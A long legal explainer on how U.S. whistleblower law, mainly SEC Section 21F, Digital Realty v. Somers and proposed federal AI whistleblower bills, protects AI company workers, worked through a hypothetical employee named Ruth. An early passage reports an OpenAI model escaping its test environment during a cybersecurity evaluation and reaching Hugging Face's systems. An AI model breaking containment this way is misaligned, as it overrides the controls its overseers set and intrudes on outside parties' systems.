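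LawAI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, think whistleblower law fits AI safety warnings poorly. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, point out that an employee can't report a violation when there is no law to violate. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government. Under Section 21F, the warning would have needed some link to investors, such as a claim by the company that its test environments were secure.

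Both sides are partly right, but the critics have the stronger argument about the gravest dangers. A company can avoid securities fraud by being honest with its investors, without making its model any safer. The SEC also has less basis for a fraud case against a company that says little about safety than against one that makes detailed promises. The SEC isn't the agency to decide whether a model is safe to release. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving AI reports have technical experts who can assess them.

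Trade secret law has the same gap. As LawAI explains, a 2016 federal statute gives people immunity when they confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who hands over test results to warn of a danger that breaks no law may not be immune.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests, since one can tell workers to use the securities laws where they can and still ask Congress for something better. Stephen Kohn is a partner in one of the law firms that encourage AI workers to use the SEC program. He also chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, which has called on Congress to pass an AI whistleblower law, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces Urgently Needed AI Whistleblower Bill*.

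Some states already protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Ganz and Koch cite New York's whistleblower law, and LawAI cites a similar one in Illinois. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at the largest developers. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers reports of danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

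### Bills that would protect warnings of danger

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect three kinds of report, none of which needs a connection to investors:

- a violation of any federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
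- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

A reasonable belief would be enough for all three. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, whether they reported to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or a manager. Unlike Section 21F, it would offer no awards.

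| Report | Does Section 21F cover it? | Would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors received false evaluation scores | Yes | Probably, as a federal violation related to AI |
| The company told investors it followed a policy it had dropped | Usually, if the policy was material | Probably, if the statement was fraudulent or if dropping the policy left a specific danger unaddressed |
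| A model is dangerous but nobody misled investors | No | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company has not responded properly |
| The company hid a breach during a funding round | It depends what investors heard | Yes, if the lapse could have let someone acquire a state-of-the-art model |

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that the phrase has been in use for decades and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. LawAI's biological weapons example would probably qualify, but a general fear that AI companies are moving too fast probably wouldn't, because it isn't specific.

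The bill's definition refers to a company's failure to respond to a danger, not to the danger itself. A researcher who reports a frightening test result the day she gets it, before her company has had time to act, might have to argue that she reasonably believed it was already failing to respond. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports of the danger.

The bill would also leave out people the company doesn't pay. Sayidali and colleagues object that unpaid academics and volunteer testers find many of the problems in AI models. They contrast the bill with the SEC program, which has long rewarded outsiders.

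According to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. In April 2026, an unofficial tracker, congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no action on the bill since Grassley introduced it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds protection for contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

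A proposed amendment becomes part of the defense bill only if the Senate adopts it or the negotiators who settle the final text include it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one that had come only from a Senate committee. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and the amendment had not become law.

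The third proposal is Section 113, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of this much larger bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues compared the three proposals and say that all of them hold workers to a reasonable-belief standard and protect reports made inside the company as well as outside it. They praise the draft more cautiously than the other two, calling it a step forward "to an extent".

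The draft would also help workers indirectly, by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists reporting duties and mandatory outside audits for developers of the most advanced models, with possible civil penalties. An employee who found that her company had skipped an audit could report a violation of federal law without having to show that the danger was substantial and specific. But the draft might also remove some state rules whose violation workers could otherwise report. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could override several state laws that impose duties on AI developers.

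The draft's sponsors had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper wrote its summary. In July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from the same project, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it passed, a company that quietly dropped its published safety policy could be breaking federal law regardless of what it had told investors. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Neither the draft nor the narrower bill had become law by early December.

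## What must a worker do before being punished in order to be protected?

A worker must report to the SEC in writing before her employer punishes her. If she has told only her boss by then, Section 21F gives her no claim, even if she can prove that the company committed fraud and fired her for mentioning it. This follows from the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), and the SEC changed its rules to match in 2020. If she works at a private company, the law may not protect her from being fired for complaining to her manager, even if she has also written to the SEC.

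### Paul Somers and the split among the courts

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a public company that owns and develops data centers, from 2010 to 2014. He told senior managers that he suspected the company of breaking securities laws, and he alleged that it fired him shortly afterwards. He hadn't gone to the SEC, although nothing had stopped him from doing so.

Because Digital Realty was a public company, Somers could have used Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects workers who report internally. But that law requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days, and he didn't file one. He sued under Dodd-Frank, because it lets a worker go straight to federal court and usually allows at least six years to sue.

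The difficulty was that two parts of Section 21F seemed to point in different directions. The definition of a whistleblower covers someone who gives information "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. But the ban on retaliation lists three things for which an employer may not punish a whistleblower:

- giving information to the SEC
- starting, testifying in or helping with an SEC investigation or case based on that information
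- making disclosures "required or protected" under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Exchange Act, a criminal law against retaliation, or any other law or rule within the SEC's jurisdiction

Sarbanes-Oxley protects complaints to a supervisor, so the clause on "required or protected" disclosures seems to cover some people who complain only to their supervisor. Somers argued that Congress must have used "whistleblower" in its everyday sense in the retaliation ban.

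The SEC agreed with him. Its 2010 draft rule followed the statutory definition, but the final rule used one definition for awards and a looser one for retaliation, under which reporting to a supervisor could be enough. The agency repeated this view in 2015.

The appeals courts disagreed about whether a worker must report to the SEC to be protected. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit held in *Asadi* that a worker must. The Second Circuit held the opposite in *Berman v. Neo@Ogilvy* (2015), with one judge dissenting. The Ninth Circuit then sided with Somers. Its majority thought that applying the statutory definition would narrow the clause on other disclosures "to the point of absurdity", because the clause would then protect only people who reported both internally and to the SEC. The majority doubted that many would do both. Judge Owens dissented because he thought the definition was clear and settled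 the question.

### How the Supreme Court read the definition

All nine justices agreed that Somers could not sue under Dodd-Frank. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that a court must follow a statute's own definition of a word. Section 21F's definitions apply throughout the section, including to its ban on retaliation. To be protected, a worker must therefore meet the definition of "whistleblower" and have been punished for one of the three listed activities. Somers had arguably done something on the list, but he was not a whistleblower under that definition when the company fired him.

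Ginsburg also pointed to the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It protects consumer finance workers who complain to their employer, without requiring them to tell a government agency. Congress could have written Section 21F the same way but didn't. According to a Senate committee report, the whistleblower program aimed to motivate people who knew of violations "to tell the SEC". Because the Court found the statute clear, it did not defer to the SEC's looser rule.

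Somers and the federal government, which supported him, mainly objected that under this reading, the clause about other disclosures would protect almost nobody. Ginsburg replied that it would protect people who report both to the SEC and to someone else. Suppose a worker tells the SEC, which must keep her identity secret, and also complains to a manager, who fires her for the complaint. If the company didn't know about the SEC report, it can't have fired her because of it, so she needs the clause on other disclosures. The clause also helps her if the company knew about both reports, because she doesn't have to prove which one led to the firing.

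To show that some whistleblowers report both internally and to the SEC, Ginsburg cited a figure supplied by the government. About 80% of the whistleblowers who received awards in 2016 had reported internally before going to the SEC. This is good evidence that people who go to the SEC have often tried their employer first. It doesn't show how many people complain only internally, and the decision excludes them from protection.

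Another objection was that a company might fire lawyers and auditors before they reached the SEC, since Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to raise some problems inside the company first. Ginsburg answered that Section 21F protects them as soon as they also tell the SEC, and that Congress may have thought Sarbanes-Oxley protected them well enough until then. That answer is reasonable for a public company like Digital Realty, but much less reassuring at a private company, where Sarbanes-Oxley mostly doesn't apply.

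Somers also objected that if two employers fired workers for identical internal complaints, only the one whose worker had also reported to the SEC would be liable, even if neither employer knew about the report. The government added that this would weaken deterrence. The Court accepted that the law would work this way but didn't find it strange, since Congress wanted information to reach the SEC and could reserve protection, like awards, for people who had supplied it.

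In the government's last example, an employee reports insider trading by his old employer to the SEC in 2012, then loses a new job in 2017 for telling his supervisor about accounting fraud. On the Court's reading, the 2012 report might make him a whistleblower. The Court declined to decide that case, but said Somers's reading had a stranger result, because Dodd-Frank might then protect an employee fired for telling the FBI about a coworker's drug dealing.

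Two groups of justices wrote separately about whether the Senate report should matter. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, relied only on the statute's text. He argued that such reports reveal little about what Congress thinks, and quoted a 1982 exchange in which Senator Bob Dole, a committee chairman, admitted that he was still reading his own committee's report. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Breyer, replied that members of Congress do rely on these reports and that they can help confirm what a text means. The disagreement made no difference to Somers. But a worker who asks a court to read Section 21F more broadly than its text to serve its purpose would probably get little support from either group, since the justices who did consult the Senate report thought the statute's purpose was to get people to report to the SEC.

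### What Rule 21F-2(d) requires

The SEC voted 3–2 in September 2020 to rewrite its definition of a whistleblower, according to Zuckerman, Stock and Krems in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Whistleblower Rules*. To be protected under the new Rule 21F-2(d), a worker must have become a whistleblower before the retaliation she is suing over, must reasonably believe that her information relates to a possible securities violation, and must have done a lawful act that the statute protects and that relates to what she told the SEC.

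**A worker must report to the SEC in writing before the retaliation.** An email, letter, fax or submission through the SEC's website counts, but a phone call doesn't. The SEC (2020) rejected a suggestion that workers should have to use Form TCR to be protected. A worker still needs the form or the online portal to qualify for an award and for the strongest confidentiality protections, but she can send an email first. The SEC (2020) said it may excuse a late form if the person files it within 30 days of first providing the information or of learning that the form is necessary.

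Some groups wanted the rule to cover spoken reports, because frightened or hurried people may phone instead of writing. The SEC replied that writing an email is not much of a burden, and that oral reports would lead to court disputes over who said what and when. The agency also enters every written tip in a database that records the date and time, which could decide a case in which a worker wrote to the SEC hours before she lost her job.

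This requirement can leave someone unprotected who never set out to be a whistleblower. The Supreme Court left the SEC free to treat testimony as a way of reporting, but the agency chose not to. If SEC investigators phone one of Ruth's colleagues and he answers their questions truthfully, he isn't yet a whistleblower under the rule. He can become one by sending them the same information in writing before the company punishes him.

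A worker is also not protected just because her company passes the information to the SEC. Several worker advocacy groups proposed requiring employers to forward internal complaints to the agency and counting the complaint as the first step in a report. The SEC thought *Digital Realty* ruled this out, because the worker herself must give information to the SEC. A worker whose company reports its own misconduct should therefore still email the SEC herself.

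The worker must have **a reasonable belief**, the same test that applies to Ruth's slide, so she is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake. The SEC refused to exclude people who took part in the wrongdoing, or to limit protection to people who meet the conditions for an award. When a worker writes to the SEC, she usually can't know whether someone else has already given it the same information.

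**The worker must have done a lawful act related to the report.** The act can be the report to the SEC itself or something else on the statute's list, such as an internal complaint that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, but only if it concerns the same subject as the report. The SEC added the same-subject requirement so that a single report would not give someone lifetime protection for complaints about unrelated matters. It promised to apply the requirement flexibly to people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules.

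A court may not be so flexible. Proskauer's *SDNY Dismisses Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claim for Lack of Protected Activity and Causation*, a post by a law firm that defends employers, describes a plaintiff who told a New York court that he had complained to the SEC but did not say what the complaint contained. The judge refused to assume that it covered everything in his lawsuit. If Ruth writes to the SEC about the slide and later complains to her manager about invented revenue, the company could argue that these are different subjects. She would be safer if she also wrote to the SEC about the revenue and kept copies.

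A worker can complain internally before reporting to the SEC and still be protected, as long as the retaliation comes after both. In the SEC's example, an employee at a public company finds invoices for goods that never left the warehouse. He tells the chief compliance officer, waits a week while nothing happens, and then emails the SEC. From then on, the company can't lawfully punish him for either report. The example assumes, however, that Sarbanes-Oxley covers his complaint to the compliance officer.

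### Does an internal complaint at a private company count?

Ruth's company is private, so she can't rely on that assumption. If she emails the SEC on Monday and complains to her manager on Tuesday, she is a whistleblower when the company fires her on Wednesday. The company cannot legally fire her because of the email. But if it knew nothing about the email and fired her only for the complaint, she is protected only if some law or rule "required or protected" the complaint, and Sarbanes-Oxley usually does neither.

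Courts enforce that limit. In one case that OSHA summarizes, a man said he lost his job for reporting questionable finances to the federal housing department. The court dismissed his Sarbanes-Oxley claim because he couldn't show that either company he sued was publicly traded.

The company's best precedent may be *Egan v. TradingScreen*, the first decision on Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision. A JD Supra summary describes TradingScreen, a financial software business, as privately held. Patrick Egan, a head of sales, told its president that the chief executive was diverting assets to another company. The board hired a law firm, which confirmed the allegations, and the chief executive then fired Egan. According to Seyfarth's *In Case Of First Impression, Court Rules That Dodd-Frank's Whistleblower Provisions Require* (2011), the New York court held that Egan's internal report fell into none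 of the categories of "required or protected" disclosures. Egan's case differs somewhat from Ruth's because he had not written to the SEC himself, but the holding about his internal report would apply to her too.

(The court also gave Egan a way out that may since have closed. It thought he could count as acting jointly with the law firm if the firm had passed his information to the SEC. The SEC's position since 2020 is that people who report only indirectly, through their employer, are not protected.)

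Saul Ewing's *E.D. Pa. Clarifies that Whistleblower Protections under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts* describes a similar case in Pennsylvania. Ann Marie Reyher, an accountant, worked at the private accounting firm Grant Thornton for less than two months. She told her supervisors about irregularities at four clients and said the firm fired her for it. Reyher argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected her complaint and that Dodd-Frank therefore did too. The court decided that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect it, so both claims failed.

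The text of Section 21F directly covers an employee fired by a private company for writing to the SEC. Saul Ewing, a law firm, concludes that the two statutes protect employees of private companies only when their complaint concerns the employer's work for a public company, which is too broad. Reyher's case can't settle what happens to employees who write to the SEC, because she had complained only to her supervisors.

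Reyher's case does show one way a private company's staff might be covered. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of private contractors that ran mutual funds, which are public. So if a private AI company keeps the books of a listed customer, and an employee complains that it is helping the customer falsify them, Sarbanes-Oxley may well protect the complaint. Ruth is complaining about her own company's fundraising, which is unrelated to work for a public company. A listed company's investment in hers wouldn't change this by itself, because an investor isn't a customer.

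In *Martensen v. Chicago Stock Exchange* (2018), the Seventh Circuit ruled against Martensen, a supervisor who checked whether traders were following the rules. He had reported to the SEC first and later lost his job over an internal complaint. According to Justia's *Martensen v. Chicago Stock Exchange, Inc* (2018), he accepted that the exchange had not fired him for the SEC report, and he didn't argue that any particular rule required or protected the internal complaint. Loeb & Loeb's *Verfuerth v. Orion Energy Systems, Inc., No. 16-3502 (Jan. 11, 2018)* describes the two reports as unrelated. Ruth could point out that both of her reports would be about the same slide, but she would still have to name a law that protects the second.

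Lawyers for a worker at a private company would have some arguments that she is protected. Section 21F forbids retaliation by any "employer", which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Expanding Scope of Whistleblower Protections* takes to include private ones. The Supreme Court used fairly general terms to describe the protection for people who report both internally and to the SEC. National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post Digital Realty*, a guide for whistleblowers, explains that the law protects an internal disclosure if the worker also told the SEC about the same subject before the retaliation. That passage makes no exception for private companies.

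The SEC's rule, reproduced in Hagens Berman's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Regulations*, may also help because it covers lawful acts performed "in connection with" the activities in the statute. An internal complaint about the slide is arguably connected with Ruth's report to the SEC about it. But the statute is narrower. It protects what a whistleblower does "in providing information" to the SEC, and telling a manager does not inform the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to an agency, so a judge might not follow the SEC's broader phrase.

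The clause on other disclosures also ends with a reference to "any other law, rule, or regulation" within the SEC's jurisdiction. In *Bussing v. COR Clearing* (2014), Julie Bussing, an executive at a brokerage clearing firm, reported to her superiors that the firm had broken the law. She said it fired her for continuing to help an inquiry by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to the law firm Proskauer, a Nebraska court held that Dodd-Frank covered her because FINRA's rules are subject to the SEC's jurisdiction and required her disclosures.

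*Digital Realty* has since overturned part of the reasoning in *Bussing*, because Bussing hadn't reported to the SEC. National Law Review's *Retaliation Plaintiff Not a Covered Whistleblower under Plain Reading of Dodd-Frank Act* describes *Price v. UBS* (2018), in which a New Jersey court applied the newer rule. It held that a man who had testified to FINRA was not a whistleblower, although the SEC oversees FINRA. But the part of *Bussing* about which rules can protect a disclosure may survive, and it could help someone at a private brokerage who also reports to the SEC. It does little for Ruth, because AI developers don't belong to FINRA and no SEC rule requires a safety researcher to tell her manager about a misleading slide.

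No appeals court seems to have decided whether Dodd-Frank protects a private company's employee who reports the same fraud to the SEC and to her manager, but is fired only for telling the manager. The company has the better argument, because the words "required or protected" must exclude some disclosures and would have almost no effect if a court accepted every internal complaint.

Ruth may be better protected if her second report goes to the FBI than if it goes to her own manager. The clause on other disclosures covers disclosures protected by 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), a criminal law that forbids retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. That law isn't limited to public companies, and defrauding investors is a federal offense. So a private company that fired Ruth for talking to the FBI, after she had written to the SEC about the same slide, would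 probably be liable under Section 21F.

### Four timelines

Suppose Ruth works at a private or public AI company. The table shows whether she could sue over losing her job.

| What happens | Public company | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| She complains only to her manager, and the company fires her for it | Not under Section 21F, but Sarbanes-Oxley covers her | Not under either law |
| She emails the SEC, then complains to her manager, and the company fires her | Yes, if either report was the reason | Yes if the SEC email was a reason, but doubtful if only the complaint was |
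| She complains to her manager, the company fires her, and she then writes to the SEC | Not under Section 21F, but Sarbanes-Oxley covers her | Not under either law |
| She sends the SEC an anonymous tip, the company never learns of it, and it fires her | Only if the reason was an internal complaint or another protected disclosure | Probably not, unless the reason was a disclosure that some other law protects |

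**If Ruth reports only internally**, as Somers did, Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection doesn't cover her. At a private company, state law may be her best hope, especially in California. At a public company, she has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, and she shouldn't wait for the outcome of an internal appeal before filing.

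If Ruth reports to the SEC first and then to her manager at a private company, much depends on what the manager knew. If she tells him about the SEC report, the company can no longer claim that it did not know. She would still have to persuade a court that the SEC report was a reason for the firing, but a dismissal two days later would be useful evidence. Telling him also means giving up her anonymity. If she does not tell him and the company fires her because it guesses that she went to the SEC, that should also count as retaliation, though it will be harder to prove.

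Courts strictly apply the requirement that a worker report to the SEC before being fired. A woman who worked at Sezzle, a payments company, alleged that it had told collection agencies that borrowers were behind on their payments when some were not. According to Proskauer's *Colorado Federal Court Dismisses SOX and Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claims Emphasizing Administrative Prerequisites*, she said the company reassigned her duties and then fired her after she raised her concerns. A copy of the post on LexBlog explains that the court dismissed her Dodd-Frank claim because she went to the SEC only after leaving. It also dismissed her Sarbanes-Oxley claim because she had never filed with OSHA, though she argued that her complaints to management should count as a filing. In *Slawin v. Bank of America Merchant Services* (2020), which Proskauer also describes, a Georgia court dismissed a former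 vice president's Dodd-Frank claim because he hadn't complained to the SEC before losing his job.

Retaliation often happens in stages, so the date of an employee's email to the SEC matters. Say Ruth complains on Monday, the company demotes her on Wednesday, she emails the SEC on Thursday, and the company fires her on Friday. She can't use Section 21F against the demotion, because she wasn't yet a whistleblower on Wednesday. She may be able to use it against the firing. But if the company can produce a memo from Wednesday recording its decision to fire her, she will have trouble showing that Thursday's email was the reason.

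Reporting to the SEC after being punished may still be worthwhile. The report could earn the worker an award and could help protect her if the company retaliates again, although former employees face difficulties of their own.

Ruth can be a whistleblower even if her tip is anonymous and her employer never learns of it, but she will have to show later that the tip was hers. A lawyer who filed it for her can help with that. It is harder to show that she was fired because of the tip. If the company dismisses her in a general round of layoffs, a secret tip gives her no claim, because the company would have dismissed her without it. The Supreme Court lets people whose employers don't know about their tips sue if they are punished for complaining internally. If Ruth works at a private company, she still has to establish which law protected her internal complaint.

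Keeping a report secret protects a worker well in practice, because a company can't punish her for a report it doesn't know about. But secrecy makes a lawsuit harder if the company knows she complained about the slide.

### Arguments for and against the rule

*Digital Realty* is very well supported as a reading of the statute. Congress defined "whistleblower" and applied the definition to the whole section, and a court that ignores a clear definition because it dislikes the result is rewriting the law. The requirement to report to the SEC is also easy to check, and it gives people a reason to tell the one agency that can act on the information, which might otherwise never hear of it.

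Business groups liked the decision for another reason. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, a note for Congress by a legislative attorney, reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared a wave of costly lawsuits if Dodd-Frank covered internal complaints. The Chamber thought workers would use Dodd-Frank to avoid the administrative process that Sarbanes-Oxley requires. But Vanatko also notes that commentators expected the decision to send more people straight to the SEC, which could cost companies more than handling complaints internally. The SEC also expected more direct reports.

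The main objection is that the rule penalizes people who trust their employer. Someone who finds a wrong number on a slide often doesn't know whether it is fraud or a typing error, so she naturally asks. At a private company in a state with weak laws, she has no protection when she does. Three groups, including the National Employment Lawyers Association, warned the SEC in 2018 that its rule would encourage companies to fire people who complained internally before they could write to the agency. An employers' group replied that a company can't retaliate for a report that hasn't been made. That is true only of reports to the SEC, because the worker has already reported the problem to the company and the company has punished her for it.

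The SEC has reduced the conflict a little. Under its 2020 rules, going straight to the agency for protection doesn't count against a whistleblower when the SEC sets an award, though using the company's own channels can still count in her favor. But the SEC kept a rule that managers, compliance staff and some others must generally wait 120 days before reporting if they want an award. They can get protection at once by writing to the SEC, but if they wait to qualify for an award, they are unprotected in the meantime. The SEC called this an appropriate compromise because it affects few people.

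A worker who knows the rule can satisfy it in ten minutes by emailing the SEC before she speaks to her manager. Most people who lose their cases learned of the rule too late. This makes it a poor rule, particularly for private AI companies. Ruth would have had no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Supreme Court could assume that Sarbanes-Oxley would protect workers who reported internally, because Somers worked for a public company and would have had a claim if he had filed it on time.

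### Bills to reverse the decision

Congress can change the definition to cover internal reports. In July 2019 the House voted 410–12 for the Whistleblower Protection Reform Act, which would have done so, but the bill never became law. Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Support for Whistleblower Protections* reports that the Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill, partly because it feared "excessive internal reporting".

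The current reform bill is the U.S. Senate's *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced on March 26, 2025, with one other Republican and two other Democrats. The bill's first listed aim in Senator Grassley's office's *Grassley, Warren Seek to Strengthen SEC Whistleblower Program* is to protect people who report to a direct superior. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025*, the bill would also allow disclosures after a job has ended, and spoken reports if someone documents them. It would also address slow award decisions, which are among the program's main problems according to NYU's *Bipartisan Bill Offers Needed Reforms to SEC Whistleblower Program* (2025).

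For workers at private AI companies, the bill could do more than restore what the SEC's old rule gave them. That rule protected an internal report only if Sarbanes-Oxley or another securities law protected it, which is why Egan and Reyher lost. The bill would protect reports to a supervisor directly, so Ruth wouldn't need a second law. If the bill had been in force, she could have complained about the slide to her manager and sued when the company fired her the next day. The bill would still require a connection to the securities laws, so unlike the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it wouldn't help a colleague who warned only that a model was dangerous.

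The National Whistleblower Center (2025) called the bill "urgently needed" in a letter supporting it. In June 2026, a bill tracker, wtfvote.us' *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025*, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Banking Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

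## What can a worker win after retaliation, and who is left out?

Say Ruth did things in the right order. She emailed the SEC about the slide, and the company then found out and fired her for it. She can ask a federal court for her job back at the same seniority, double her lost pay, and her legal costs. For a well-paid engineer, that can exceed a million dollars, though it may be far less if she quickly finds another job. Contractors and most staff at overseas offices probably can't claim any of it.

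### What a court can order

The U.S. Code doubles the back pay "otherwise owed" and adds interest. The legal costs include expert witnesses and reasonable attorneys' fees.

Suppose Ruth earned $400,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months before the court rules. Her back pay is $600,000, and doubling makes it $1.2 million before interest. But courts in employment cases generally expect a fired worker to look for another job, and they subtract what she earns from it. If Ruth took a $300,000 job after six months, she would have lost $200,000 while unemployed and another $100,000 over the following year, which doubles to $600,000. Her lawyer might ask the court to double the full $600,000 before subtracting her new earnings, which would leave $900,000, but the words "otherwise owed" suggest that the subtraction comes first.

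An AI researcher who is fired and joins a rival at the same salary a month later has lost only about $33,000 in pay, which Dodd-Frank doubles to about $67,000. Recovering legal fees may matter more to her than back pay, because a lawyer who can collect fees from the company can afford to take a case with modest damages.

Section 21F doesn't list emotional distress, reputational harm, or punitive damages among its remedies. Sarbanes-Oxley entitles a worker to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", including special damages, but it doesn't double back pay. In *Jones v. SouthPeak Interactive* (2015), a federal appeals court held that this relief covers emotional distress. State law can provide more. A worker can bring several of these claims together but can't collect the same lost salary twice.

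Sanford Wadler's case shows how much each law can add. Bio-Rad, a listed maker of laboratory equipment, fired Wadler, its top lawyer, after he told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. In 2017 a jury in California awarded him $2.96 million in back pay and $5 million in punitive damages, and the judge doubled the back pay under Dodd-Frank. Wadler hadn't gone to the SEC before he was fired, so after the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty*, an appeals court took away the extra $2.96 million in 2019. He kept the rest because of a claim under California law.

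Ruth may not want reinstatement if it means returning to the executive she reported, and a start-up may have closed by the time she wins. Under other employment laws, courts often award "front pay" in such cases, which compensates for future lost earnings. Section 21F doesn't mention front pay. A court might still grant it as a substitute for reinstatement, but would have little reason to double it, since the doubling applies to back pay.

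### Deadlines and arbitration

Congress worded the deadline for suing unclearly. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. A separate clause bars any suit after ten years. If the earlier of the two shorter deadlines controlled, nobody could sue after six years, and the ten-year limit would be pointless. So a worker probably has until the later one. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has described the limit as six years. But someone who has lost her job usually knows it the same day, so Ruth would be wise to sue within three years and avoid the dispute. If her company is public, her Sarbanes-Oxley complaint is due much sooner.

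A worker who signed an arbitration agreement when she was hired, as many technology workers do, may not be able to take her claim to court. The Dodd-Frank Act banned such agreements for Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims, but Congress put no similar ban in Section 21F. Two federal appeals courts, in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019), held that employers can force Dodd-Frank retaliation claims into arbitration. An arbitrator can award the same double back pay, but the hearing is usually private and a worker who loses has very little chance of appeal. This gap is serious for staff at private AI companies, who mostly can't use Sarbanes-Oxley.

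### Do shares and options count as back pay?

At an AI start-up, equity may be worth more than salary, and the company usually cancels the unvested part when someone leaves. Section 21F doesn't define back pay, so a worker who wants it to include lost equity would have to rely on cases under other employment laws.

In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), a federal appeals court let a supermarket executive recover gains he had missed on stock options after the company fired him because of his age. By the same reasoning, options that would have vested between Ruth's dismissal and the court's judgment are part of what the company would have paid her. The company would argue that Congress meant only wages, and that under the option plan her vesting ended the day she left, whatever the reason. Ruth has the stronger argument. She left only because the company broke the law, and equity is part of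 the pay for many AI employees.

Safeway's shares had a market price, which a private company's shares do not. Suppose Ruth's options vest at 1,000 shares a month and let her buy each share for $10. Over 18 months she loses 18,000 options. A court could value them in several ways:

| Source of the share price | Price | Lost gain on 18,000 options | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appraisal the company uses for tax purposes | $30 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
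| A recent tender offer to employees | $60 | $900,000 | $1,800,000 |
| The latest funding round | $75 | $1,170,000 | $2,340,000 |

The tender offer is probably the best guide, because employees actually sold at that price. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which get paid first if the company is sold, so the price in a funding round tends to overstate what an employee's ordinary shares are worth. The tax appraisal is too low if it is months old, and companies like a low figure because it lets them offer new staff cheaper options. The company's expert would also ask for a discount because Ruth couldn't have sold the shares freely.

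The valuation date also matters. In *Scully v. US WATS* (2001), a contract dispute, an appeals court approved valuing an executive's options as of the date the company wrongly refused to honor them. If an AI company's valuation triples in a year, Ruth would prefer the date of the judgment. If the company went public before then, its shares would have a market price, but the company could object that she might have sold earlier.

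Her own tip could also hurt her here. If the company's valuation depended on the false 97% figure, its lawyers could argue that the true value of her options was much lower. That argument would be embarrassing in open court because it partly concedes the fraud, but a company that had already settled with the SEC might still make it.

Options that would vest after the judgment look more like future earnings. Reinstatement could restart the vesting, and the order to restore Ruth's seniority may help her get credit for the missing months. Options that had already vested raise a different problem, because many start-ups give departing staff about 90 days to buy the shares or lose them. If Ruth had 20,000 vested options, she would need $200,000, plus any tax, just as her salary stopped. She could argue that she lost the shares because she was fired, but a court might see that loss as separate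 from back pay and decline to double it. Companies have also threatened to cancel vested equity unless departing staff sign restrictive agreements, which can break a separate SEC rule.

### Contractors, outside testers and former employees

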